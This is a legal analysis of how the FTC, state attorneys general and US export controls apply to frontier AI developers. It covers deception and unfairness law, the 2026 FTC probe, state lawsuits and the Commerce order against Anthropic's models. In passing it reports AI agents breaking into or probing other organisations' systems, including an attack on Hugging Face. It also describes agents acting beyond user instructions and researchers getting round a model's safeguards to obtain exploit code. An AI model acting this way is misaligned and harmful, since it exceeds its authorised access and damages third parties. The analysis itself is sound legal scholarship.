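# Which Commercial Actions of Frontier AI Developers Regulators Can Reach

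## What it means for a regulator to have jurisdiction

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They sell access to these models over the internet, license or publish them, use them internally, rent out computing power, and sign contracts with governments. Several public bodies regulate parts of this business. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer-protection and competition law, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls on civilian and dual-use items. In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. These regulators draw their powers from separate statutes, and whether each statute's rules apply depends on particular facts, such as a sale in commerce, an export,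 or the first supply of a model on the European market.

A regulator's jurisdiction is its legal authority over a given actor, act and place. A jurisdictional trigger is a fact, such as an export, that brings conduct under that authority.

Lawyers distinguish between jurisdiction over subject matter (the kind of activity), over persons and over territory. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Arlington v. FCC* (2013), Justice Antonin Scalia imagined a statute that lets an agency stop any "common carrier" from imposing unreasonable conditions on access to its facilities. The persons are common carriers, which are businesses such as railways or telephone companies that have to serve all comers, and the subject matter is conditions on access. The imagined statute doesn't mention territory, so US courts would presume that Congress meant it to cover only conduct inside the country.

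### Authority, breach, liability and inquiry

An agency can have authority over an act and still lose its case. For example, the FTC may have jurisdiction over a developer's advertisement but fail to show that the advertisement was deceptive. Lawyers call the question of whether the developer broke the law "the merits". Conduct can also cause harm and fall outside every agency's statute.

Civil liability does not require a regulator to have jurisdiction. A customer who sues a developer for damages relies on contract or tort law, and needs a court with power over the defendant. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, combined regulation with civil liability. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), the bill would have required developers to submit safety plans for their largest models and imposed a separate duty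 of reasonable care to avoid catastrophic harm. The state attorney general could have sought damages after a breach had caused such harm.

A regulator may also have the power to investigate, which legislators often grant in separate words. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute that lets the President act against foreign threats, lists "investigate" alongside "regulate", "prohibit" and six other verbs. The U.S. Supreme Court majority in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) treated each verb as authorising a distinct action.

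An agency often needs documents to find out whether it has jurisdiction, so US courts apply a lenient standard when enforcing its demands. The classic statement of that standard is in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), in which the FTC had ordered salt producers to report how they were complying with an earlier order. The Supreme Court held that a demand is valid if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant.

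A court can find a demand for information "within the agency's authority" without deciding whether the agency may regulate the conduct in question. In *Endicott Johnson Corp. v. Perkins* (1943), the Secretary of Labor wanted payroll records from a shoe manufacturer's plants, and the company replied that the statute did not cover those plants. The trial judge wanted to decide coverage first, but the Supreme Court held that he had to enforce the subpoena and let the Secretary make the initial decision on coverage. In *FTC v. Ken Roberts Co.* (2001), sellers of courses on commodity trading argued that Congress had given other agencies exclusive authority over their business. The federal appeals court in Washington enforced the FTC's demands because it would refuse only where the lack of jurisdiction was obvious. The FTC's demands to AI developers in 2026 therefore settle very little about which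 of the developers' acts the agency may ultimately regulate. A company can still object that a demand is vague, irrelevant or unreasonably burdensome.

Congress can also grant a power to collect information without a power to restrict anything. The main AI example is President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which told the Commerce Department to make developers of certain powerful models report on their training runs, the security of their model weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up a model) and the results of adversarial tests. This reporting duty gave the government information about training runs but no power to block them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a memorandum written while the order was in force, traces the duty mainly to section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute. Section 705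 lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security had mostly used it for one-off surveys of defence-related industries, and had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. Critics objected that the Act concerns production, not restriction. The memorandum describes that argument as weak, but an open-ended duty to report as unusual. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

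### Five questions

Whether a regulator can reach a particular act by a developer depends on five questions, which must be answered separately for each statute.

1. Who acted? A statute may cover any business, or only carriers, exporters or developers above a certain size.
2. What was supplied? The use of a model, a copy of its weights and an hour on a computer chip are different things.
3. Which act does the statute name? "Sell", "export", "deploy" and "place on the market" overlap without being synonyms.
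4. Where did it happen?
5. Which exemption applies?

If the answer to any of the first four questions falls outside the statute, or an exemption covers the act, that statute does not give the regulator jurisdiction over the act. Another statute still may. For example, a sale that is not an export can still be a sale in commerce.

Legislators can base a law's coverage mainly on the model, the company or the use. SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and a later version also required that training cost at least $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from September 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the compute threshold. They would instead base coverage on the company, for instance on how much it spends each year on AI research and development. The size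 of o1-mini would then not matter, and the rules could also cover conduct that has little to do with any one model, such as how a firm guards its algorithmic secrets. Other laws are based on use, so the same model may or may not be covered, depending on what a customer does with it.

US export rules can treat showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, even if the item never leaves the country. The rules generally do not cover software that its owner has published without restricting further distribution. The Institute for Law & AI therefore concludes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) generally cannot use them to stop the release of free and open-source software, regardless of what the software can do.

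### Private business and danger

Commercial activity is not exempt from regulation just because it is private, since most economic regulation governs private business. The Securities and Exchange Commission regulates trading between private parties, and US law, as Ball and Ramakrishnan observe, has regulated corporate entities for centuries. Companies under investigation sometimes say that what they sell, and to whom, is their private business. This may be true, but a developer that wants to escape a statute still has to find wording in it that excludes the developer.

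A serious danger does not by itself give a regulator jurisdiction. Officials may be right that a model could help someone attack a power grid and still have no statute that lets them act on it. Tobacco is the standard example. The Food and Drug Administration claimed jurisdiction over cigarettes in the 1990s, on strong evidence that they kill, but the Supreme Court held in 2000 that Congress had not given it that power. Congress did so by statute in 2009. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in *Learning Resources* that a statute dealing with major problems does not necessarily delegate every major power its text might conceivably support. The Institute for Law & AI reached a similar conclusion about AI. Its memorandum treats the possibility that frontier models could assist biological, chemical or cyber attacks as serious, but concludes that existing authorities cannot support a complete system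 for tracking and licensing those models.

The word "proprietary" causes confusion here because it has two meanings, neither of which puts a company outside a regulator's reach. In the technology industry it means owned, and usually secret. A developer that keeps its weights on its own servers and guards them as a trade secret has a proprietary model. In public law it describes what a body does as an owner or trader in a market. A city acts in a proprietary capacity when it sells electricity to households and in a governmental capacity when it polices the streets. One meaning can apply without the other. For example, a company that publishes its weights to win customers for its other products has given up secrecy but is still trading.

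### What developers do commercially

Developers' acts fall into seven groups, which differ mainly in what the outsider receives and who controls the model afterwards.

| Act | What the outsider receives | Who runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| General model access | Use of the model, for anyone who accepts the terms | The developer or a cloud provider |
| Restricted access | The same use, sold only to customers whom the developer or a government has approved | The developer or a cloud provider |
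| Licensing of weights | A copy of the weights, under a contract | Usually the customer |
| Open release | A copy of the weights, for anyone to download | Anyone with the hardware |
| Computing rental | Time on chips in a data centre | The customer, who brings the software |
| Internal use | Nothing | The developer, for its own research, testing and other work |
| Government contracts | Any of the above, or custom work | Depends on the contract |

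Nobody can recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a developer can cut off access within minutes. This seems to make open release the stronger candidate for regulation, but the export rules exempt published material and so treat publication more leniently than private supply. A statute about sales covers a sale to fifty vetted customers as fully as a public launch, unless it sets a threshold or requires supply to the public. Internal use is hardest to reach under a statute triggered by a sale or transfer, because the developer supplies nothing to anyone outside.

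None of the seven actions is a legal category. Old statutes use terms like "technology", "services" or "transactions", and someone has to decide whether those terms cover a customer typing a question into a model.

### Who has the last word

In the United States, judges now decide how far an agency's jurisdiction extends, subject to Congress's power to change the statute. Until 2024, the agency itself often decided. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if that reading was permissible. *Arlington* extended this rule to an agency's reading of its own powers. In that case, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had given local authorities 90 or 150 days to decide on applications for wireless antennas, under a statute that required decisions "within a reasonable period of time". Two Texas cities argued that the FCC had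 no authority to interpret that provision, and that a court should decide that question without deferring to the agency.

Scalia, writing for the majority, rejected the idea that questions of jurisdiction form a special class in which courts owe no deference to an agency's interpretation. One brief had defined them as the "who, what, where, and when" of regulatory power, and he answered that every application of a statute raises the same questions. Congress prescribes both an agency's power to act and how it acts, so an agency that misuses its authority exceeds the law as much as one that has none. His argument was about deference, so jurisdiction remains separate from the merits of a case against a company. For example, whether the FTC may regulate an advertisement is a different question from whether the advertisement deceived anyone.

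Roberts, who dissented in *Arlington*, wrote the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which overruled *Chevron* in a dispute over a fisheries rule. According to the official syllabus, courts must exercise independent judgment on whether an agency has acted within its authority and may not defer to it merely because a statute is ambiguous. Deference is perhaps least appropriate, the syllabus adds, when the ambiguity concerns the agency's own power. The decision rejected Scalia's conclusion that courts must defer, but his argument that jurisdictional questions are not a special class largely survives, since judges now decide all questions about an agency's statutory authority for themselves.

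*Loper Bright* overruled *Chevron*, but courts may still find an agency's view informative, especially where it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. Congress can also expressly leave a matter to an agency's discretion. The court then decides the limits of that delegation and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. Earlier holdings that a specific agency action was lawful still stand, even if they relied on *Chevron*. *Loper Bright* did not overrule the cases on investigative demands, so an agency may still obtain documents on a theory of jurisdiction that a court later rejects.

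Under the major questions doctrine, a U.S. agency also needs clear authorization from Congress to claim very large powers. In *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied on a Clean Air Act provision that let it set emission limits based on the "best system of emission reduction". It had used the provision only a handful of times since 1970. The EPA read "system" to include moving electricity generation from coal to gas and renewables, with coal's share of national generation falling from 38% in 2014 to 27% by 2030. The Supreme Court found no "clear congressional authorization" for a power of that size, partly because the provision was old and obscure, the claimed power was new, the economic stakes were very high, and Congress had repeatedly rejected a similar programme.

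The Court's latest application of the major questions doctrine, in *Learning Resources*, left the doctrine's standing less certain. President Trump had read IEEPA's power to "regulate … importation" as a power to impose tariffs of any size on any country. Six justices rejected that reading, but only three of them, Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, relied on the doctrine. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary statutory interpretation was sufficient, and the other three justices dissented. The Federalist Society's *Major Questions Doctrine*, an event on the ruling, identifies at least four different views of the doctrine in the opinions, and The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) says the doctrine now "appears more tenuous".

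### An old statute and a new service

Suppose that decades ago Congress authorized an agency to license the "transfer" of sensitive "technical data" to foreign persons. The agency now announces that a foreign customer who pays to use a model on an American server receives such a transfer. The 2026 US order against Anthropic's models raised the similar question of whether giving someone access to a model can be an export.

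In 2013 the agency would have had a strong advantage, because "transfer" can be read in several ways and the agency would have needed only a permissible reading. Today a court would look for the best one. The developer would argue that the customer receives only answers, not the weights. The agency might reply that the answers can contain the sensitive data, and could present tests showing how often they do. A judge may well consider the tests, which concern technical fact, but would decide what "transfer" means without deferring to the agency. If Congress had written "transfer, as the agency may define it", the agency would have far more freedom to define the term, within any limits set by the rest of the statute.

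The size of the claim also matters. An order about one customer, or about one narrow set of technical data, looks like the ordinary work of a licensing agency. A rule requiring every developer to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to any capable model looks much more like the EPA's plan for the power grid, especially if Congress has considered and declined to enact such a licensing system. Scalia's imaginary carrier agency went further by declaring internet providers to be common carriers and then capping their monthly fee at $25. He called its jurisdiction "doubly questionable". An agency that claimed authority over model access and then dictated its price would likewise have to defend both its authority over access and its power to set the price.

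A statute about foreign trade might escape the major questions doctrine more easily than a domestic one. In *Learning Resources*, the U.S. Supreme Court's three dissenters would have made an exception for foreign affairs. Chief Justice Roberts refused one for tariffs, which the Constitution gives to Congress alone, but expressly left open whether one might apply to other powers that touch foreign affairs. No majority has settled the question. Even if the doctrine doesn't apply, a court could still rule against the agency on the ordinary meaning of the statute, as three justices did in rejecting the tariffs.

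A court's ruling may also come late. In 2016 the Supreme Court suspended the EPA's plan before it took effect, so power companies did not have to comply while they waited for the 2022 ruling. Importers, however, had to pay the tariffs, and The Regulatory Review reports that the government collected more than $200 billion before it lost. A developer ordered to cut off its customers has to obey unless it persuades a court to suspend the order, even if the agency is later found to have had no jurisdiction.

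## Sales in commerce and consumer protection law

The Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 is the broadest US statute on what companies sell. Section 5 prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". It also prohibits unfair methods of competition, which the disputes of 2026 hardly involve. The section mentions no product or technology. It applies to AI models, as it does to mattresses and diet pills, because companies trade in them.

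### "In or affecting commerce"

The FTC Act defines commerce as trade among US states or with foreign countries. Section 5 originally covered only practices "in commerce", so in *FTC v. Bunte Brothers* (1941) the Supreme Court held that the FTC could not stop a candy maker from selling sweets by a kind of lottery inside Illinois, even if the practice hurt competitors in other states. Congress added "or affecting" in 1975, so a local sale now counts if it affects interstate trade. A model sold over the internet usually crosses state lines anyway. Since 2006 the Act has also covered foreign commerce that foreseeably injures people in the United States or involves important conduct there, so it applies to a foreign developer with American users.

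Section 5 sets no minimum number of customers, so it covers restricted access as fully as a general launch. It doesn't require customers to pay, either. The FTC has brought cases against Facebook, whose users pay nothing, and it could treat a free chatbot the same way. A commercial developer that gives away its model weights to attract business would probably be covered too.

### Deception

The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A company's statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money.

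Suppose a developer advertises that its agent never acts outside a user's instructions, while its own test logs show that the agent sometimes does. The FTC could bring a deception case before the agent had harmed any customers. If the developer had said nothing about this, the FTC would have to show that the omission made the rest of the developer's marketing misleading.

In July 2026 the FTC proposed to apply this test to the way developers shape a model's answers. DiResta's *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation* explains that, under the proposal, consumers reasonably expect AI systems to aim for accuracy because companies have marketed them as giving the best output possible within technical limits. A company that distorts the output for an undisclosed purpose may therefore deceive consumers. Mint's *‘Everyone should be deeply suspicious’* describes the key issue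 as what companies promise about their chatbots rather than every answer the chatbots give. It also reports an argument that the FTC's legal reach may be narrower than its political language suggests.

In Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller objects that the FTC identified no false advertisement or deceived consumer in its proposal, and that it ignored Supreme Court decisions protecting interactive software as speech. In one of these, *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court gave video games full First Amendment protection even though companies sell them for profit. Techdirt calls the proposal a novel theory of deception used "to control what AI chatbots say". The objection is strongest where the FTC infers a promise of accuracy from general marketing. It is much weaker where a developer knowingly makes a specific, false factual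 claim about its product, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising.

### Unfairness

A practice can be unfair even if the company has told no lies. Congress wrote the test into the Act in 1994. The FTC may declare a practice unfair only if it

1. causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers,
2. which consumers cannot reasonably avoid themselves, and
3. which benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh.

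Under the provision, the FTC "shall have no authority" to call a practice unfair unless all three parts are met. The limits on the agency's power therefore overlap with the merits of its case more than they do under most statutes.

A developer might sell access to a model that is good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and a customer might use it to break into the records of a chain of dental clinics and sell the patients' data. The clinics and patients would have had no dealings with the developer.

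Stolen data and the fraud that follows are substantial injuries. The customer plainly caused them, and the developer will argue that only the customer did. The FTC's best answer is *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015), in which hackers broke into a hotel group's computers three times and stole guests' payment details. A federal appeals court held that a company can be liable for foreseeable harm even if a criminal was the more immediate cause. The FTC would therefore look for evidence that the developer foresaw the attack, such as tests in which the model completed similar break-ins, or earlier reports of misuse. The comparison is imperfect because Wyndham had collected its guests' data and failed to protect it, whereas the developer in the example never held the patients' data.

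It is also unclear whether someone who has bought nothing from the developer is a "consumer", which the Act does not define. Courts have accepted injuries to people who had no dealings with the defendant, so the patients probably qualify. Whether the clinics qualify is more doubtful. The FTC often treats small businesses as consumers when someone sells them something, but the clinics bought nothing and suffered a break-in. The FTC would do better to build its case on the patients. The same difficulty would arise over Hugging Face, the AI platform that OpenAI's agents attacked in July 2026, unless the FTC could show harm to the platform's users.

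The second part of the test favours the FTC because patients cannot inspect a clinic's software or control which models criminals may buy. The developer could argue that the clinics should have installed a security update, but that has little bearing on what the patients could have done.

The third part depends heavily on how the FTC describes the practice. If the FTC objects to selling the model at all, the developer can count as a benefit every hospital and bank that used the model to find and repair flaws in its own systems. If it objects to selling the model without checking who customers are or watching for attacks, the only benefits to weigh are the cost and delay the developer avoided. The FTC is much more likely to win on the narrower description, which would also leave the developer free to sell the model with better safeguards.

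### Supplying a tool that others misuse

Two FTC cases support different conclusions about the dental clinics. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the defendant ran Qchex, a website where users could create and send cheques. A user typed in a name and a bank account number, and Qchex produced a cheque without properly verifying that the user controlled the account. Fraudsters took advantage of this, and over about six years Qchex froze more than 13,000 user accounts for fraud, after those accounts had produced cheques worth some $400 million.

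The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Neovi had itself injured consumers by creating and delivering the unverified cheques. Neovi argued that the fraudsters had caused the harm, but the court held that several parties can cause one injury. The victims were bank account holders, most of whom had never heard of Qchex and so could not have avoided the harm. Many had to spend time and money recovering their losses, and the court counted that as injury even where a bank eventually repaid them.

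Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with a feature for drafting customer reviews. In 2024 the FTC alleged that the tool invented specific details users had not supplied, and that some subscribers had generated thousands of reviews. Rytr settled and accepted an order barring it from selling a review-writing service. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, and his colleague Melissa Holyoak dissented. Zweifel-Keegan recounts in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial and unavoidable injury, and that the FTC overstretches its authority when it penalises a developer because other people could misuse a general tool.

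Ferguson became chairman in January 2025. That July, President Trump's AI Action Plan directed the FTC to review its earlier orders and seek to set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC set aside the Rytr order in December 2025. According to Zweifel-Keegan, it had concluded that the original case did not meet the legal requirements of Section 5.

Differences in evidence and conduct help reconcile the two outcomes. The FTC had evidence of very large losses through Qchex, whereas its complaint against Rytr rested mainly on what users might do with the drafts. Neovi also performed the harmful act itself, by making and delivering each cheque, while a Rytr user still had to post the review. *Neovi* binds federal trial courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. The Rytr order was a settlement that the FTC itself later set aside, so neither the order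 nor its reversal binds a court, and a future Commission could return to the earlier view.

A developer that sells model access looks more like Neovi than Rytr did. If a customer uses the model in an attack, the developer's servers carry out each step, and the developer can watch the traffic and close the account. A developer that licenses weights has a better defence, because the customer runs the model and the developer may never learn what happened. In either case, the FTC would want a record of real victims, or strong evidence that victims were likely, before it relied on *Neovi*.

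### Who is exempt

Section 5 gives the FTC power over "persons, partnerships, or corporations" but exempts several kinds of business, mainly banks, savings institutions, federal credit unions, airlines and "common carriers subject to the Acts to regulate commerce". Banks are exempt because of their legal status, and banking regulators police their unfair and deceptive practices instead. A bank that builds its own model is therefore outside the FTC's authority, but the FTC can still reach a developer that sells a model to the bank.

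The exemption for common carriers works differently. In 2014 the FTC sued AT&T Mobility for selling "unlimited" data plans and then sharply slowing heavy users' connections. AT&T's telephone service made it a common carrier. The company argued that this status exempted everything it did, including mobile data, which the communications regulator did not treat as a common-carrier service at the time. It pointed out that a neighbouring exemption, for meat packers, applies only "insofar as" another statute covers them, and that the carrier exemption has no such wording.

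A three-judge Ninth Circuit panel accepted the argument in 2016, but a larger panel of the court reversed that result in *FTC v. AT&T Mobility* (2018). The larger panel held that Congress had long understood a company to be a common carrier only when it was providing common-carrier services, so the exemption covers only those services. The FTC could therefore pursue AT&T over its data plans, though not over its telephone service.

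The same reasoning applies to a company such as Google, which sells phone plans as well as AI models. Its phone business does not exempt its model sales from the FTC's consumer-protection authority. If Congress made model access a common-carrier service, the FTC would lose that authority over model access but keep it over the developer's other business.

The FTC Act covers a corporation only if it carries on business for its own profit or that of its members, which excludes true charities. Nonprofit status alone does not exempt a corporation. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court held that the FTC had jurisdiction over a nonprofit association because it provided substantial economic benefits to its dentist members.

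The FTC has authority over public benefit corporations, a form that Anthropic has and OpenAI's operating company adopted in 2025. Directors of such a company must weigh a public purpose written into its charter alongside shareholders' interests, but the company still does business for profit and may pay dividends. Anthropic, for example, applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. A public mission can also add legal exposure, since a company that uses it to win customers is making claims about its own conduct. The foundation that controls OpenAI has a better argument for exemption, but an exemption for the foundation would not cover the operating company.

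The exemption for charities also protects them less from investigations than from orders. The FTC can send a civil investigative demand, its form of subpoena in consumer-protection cases, to any person who may hold relevant material. Its 2026 investigation also covers METR, a nonprofit that analyses AI incidents. METR might therefore have to hand over documents about OpenAI even if the FTC could never bring a Section 5 case against METR itself.

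### Voluntary promises and the White House Accord

Section 5 does not require companies to publish a privacy policy or a safety policy, but a company that publishes a false one can be guilty of deception. For example, the FTC brought cases against American firms that falsely claimed to take part in the Privacy Shield, a voluntary 2016 arrangement for moving personal data from the EU.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence raises the same possibility for AI safety. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the four layers the companies agreed to: internal controls that monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers; an internal team that checks that the controls work; independent assessments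 by outside auditors; and an independent committee of each company's board that receives the reports and sees that problems are fixed. The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding", but Zweifel-Keegan writes that the FTC can enforce commitments of this kind.

To do so, the FTC would first need to identify a representation to consumers. It helps that the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* mentions building "trust with customers and the public", and that the White House and several signatories publicised it. The FTC would then have to show that a reasonable reader would take the text as a firm promise. The evidence on this is mixed. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* complains that the document uses "should" throughout and sets no deadlines, but The Western Journal also quotes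 a closing line declaring that the signatories' companies "are committed to doing this".

A promise to have an independent board committee receive the audit reports is easier to test than a promise of "robust" controls, because whether controls are robust is largely a matter of opinion. A company that has not yet formed the committee could still answer that the Accord set no deadline. Its position would be much worse if it told customers that an outside auditor was checking its models when it had hired none. The FTC would also have to show that the promise was material. A hospital choosing between two developers might well care about independent audits, but someone who wants help with a cover letter may not.

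Deception law holds companies to what they say, so it gives them a reason to say less. A developer can avoid future liability by openly withdrawing a promise, and one that never promised outside audits has no such promise to break. A statute requiring the audits would apply in both cases.

### The FTC's investigation

On 30 September 2026, the day after the signing, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that the agency gave no details and did not say whether it had found any violation. The investigation began earlier in the year, after a series of incidents, most of them during testing, in which AI agents entered or probed other organisations' systems. A senior official told Reuters that the investigation covered the whole industry.

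The FTC sent the formal demands to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that each ran to more than 50 pages and covered documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. This mix of documents fits a deception case, in which investigators compare what a company told the public with what its staff knew. The FTC also planned to send demands to outside AI organisations later.

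On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An agency spokesperson said individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic filed its papers for a share sale the same day. It warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models, and that the company would probably remain under disproportionate government scrutiny. By 4 November the FTC had taken no formal action against Anthropic and had given no date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

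Anthropic's warning about design changes reflects how Section 5 cases usually end, with an order that governs the company's conduct, often for 20 years. Such an order could impose detailed testing and security duties on a developer that appear nowhere in the Act. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main route to refunds for victims, but the penalties for breaking an order are heavy. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating an order from 2012.

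### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

State attorneys general enforce their own states' consumer-protection statutes, many of them modelled on Section 5, and can often seek penalties for a first violation. On 14 October, the day of the FTC's demands, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. The states coordinated, but each sued in its own courts. Florida had filed a similar case in June.

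Most of the allegations concern ChatGPT's effect on users. The states claim that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged self-harm while OpenAI presented it as safe. They also rely on the incidents with agents. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they accuse OpenAI of misleading people into believing that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. This is a way to bring a developer's testing under sales law, since the states can point to what OpenAI told customers about the tests. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

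Some of the remedies the states seek go well beyond advertising. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports that Arkansas wants to restrict advanced AI testing and the development of self-improving models until OpenAI adds further safeguards. A judge who found that OpenAI had misled parents could readily order it to stop making those claims, but to restrict its research, Arkansas would need to connect that research to the violation or to some other unlawful act. The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* notes that the states also allege a public nuisance, an old ground for stopping activities that endanger a community's health. That claim may help them because it does not depend on a false statement.

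### Whether existing law is enough

Ferguson maintains that regulators should use existing laws. At a Reuters event on 25 September, reported in The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*, he rejected descriptions of agents as having their own desires. He said reviews of the logs had shown the systems carrying out instructions, and suggested that the developers who gave those instructions would be liable. He added that the FTC's authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches might extend to AI developers.

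His predecessor Lina Khan, whose approach to AI he often opposed, agrees on the basic point. Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* quotes her as saying there is "no AI exemption from laws already on the books".

Ferguson's account suits a developer that runs its own agents in a test, because the developer gave the instruction. It helps the dental patients much less, because in their case the customer instructed the model. If the model is merely a tool, the customer would be responsible under Ferguson's reasoning. His dissent in the Rytr case supports the same conclusion. To hold the seller responsible, the FTC would have to argue, as it did against Neovi, that supplying the tool without adequate checks was itself the unfair practice.

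Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee that the hacking statutes fit autonomous agents poorly. The main federal one, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intentional access, and a developer may not have intended its agent to access a particular system. Section 5 partly fills that gap because it does not require intent, but the FTC would still have to prove either deception or all three parts of the unfairness test.

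Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, reports that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI renewed their calls for tighter rules on 30 November. Ferguson suspects that large developers want rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow. That may be true of their interests, but it doesn't answer the complaint that Section 5 contains no system for approving models before release. The FTC can ask a court to stop a company that is "about to violate" the law before anyone is harmed, but it must still identify a particular unlawful practice. Selling a dangerous model with honest warnings and sensible checks may not be one.

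## Whether giving access to a model is an export

The FTC Act has no system for approving a product before a company sells it, but US export law does. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to stop Anthropic from giving any foreigner access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut both models down worldwide. The department's authority to require this licence depends mainly on whether using a model over the internet, without receiving a copy of it, counts as receiving an export.

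### The terms of export law

BIS gets its powers mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the Export Administration Regulations contain the detailed rules. An item under these regulations can be a commodity, software or technology. "Technology" here means information, such as a blueprint or an engineer's explanation, that someone needs to develop, produce or use another item.

To export an item is to send or take it out of the United States by any means, including email. The rules also cover reexports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a single foreign country.

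If a company releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the "deemed export" rule treats this as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residence. A foreign person is, roughly, a company organised abroad or anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, such as a Canadian engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa.

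A company releases technology when it reveals the technology to someone, for example by letting a visitor inspect a machine closely enough to learn how to build one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that in a 2016 rule BIS did not treat "theoretical or potential access" as a release, because such access reveals nothing.

Most exports need no licence. Whether one does depends on the item, the destination, the customer and the intended use. BIS usually sets these requirements in public rules, but it can also send a single company a private "is informed" letter requiring a licence for certain transactions. It doesn't have to publish a draft or invite comments first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to US makers of chips and chip-making equipment,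 usually about particular customers in China, and that public restrictions often follow.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on promoting advanced AI innovation and security. It directed federal agencies to set up a voluntary system for developers to show the government their most capable models before release. According to HSF Kramer (2026), the review could last up to 30 days and would focus on advanced cyber capabilities. The order expressly created no mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permit requirements.

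Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

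Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Their report reached the government. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dispute that followed. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic described the bypass as narrow and the flaws it revealed as minor.

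On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the company had to obtain a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person anywhere. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited a risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models, but gave no evidence for it.

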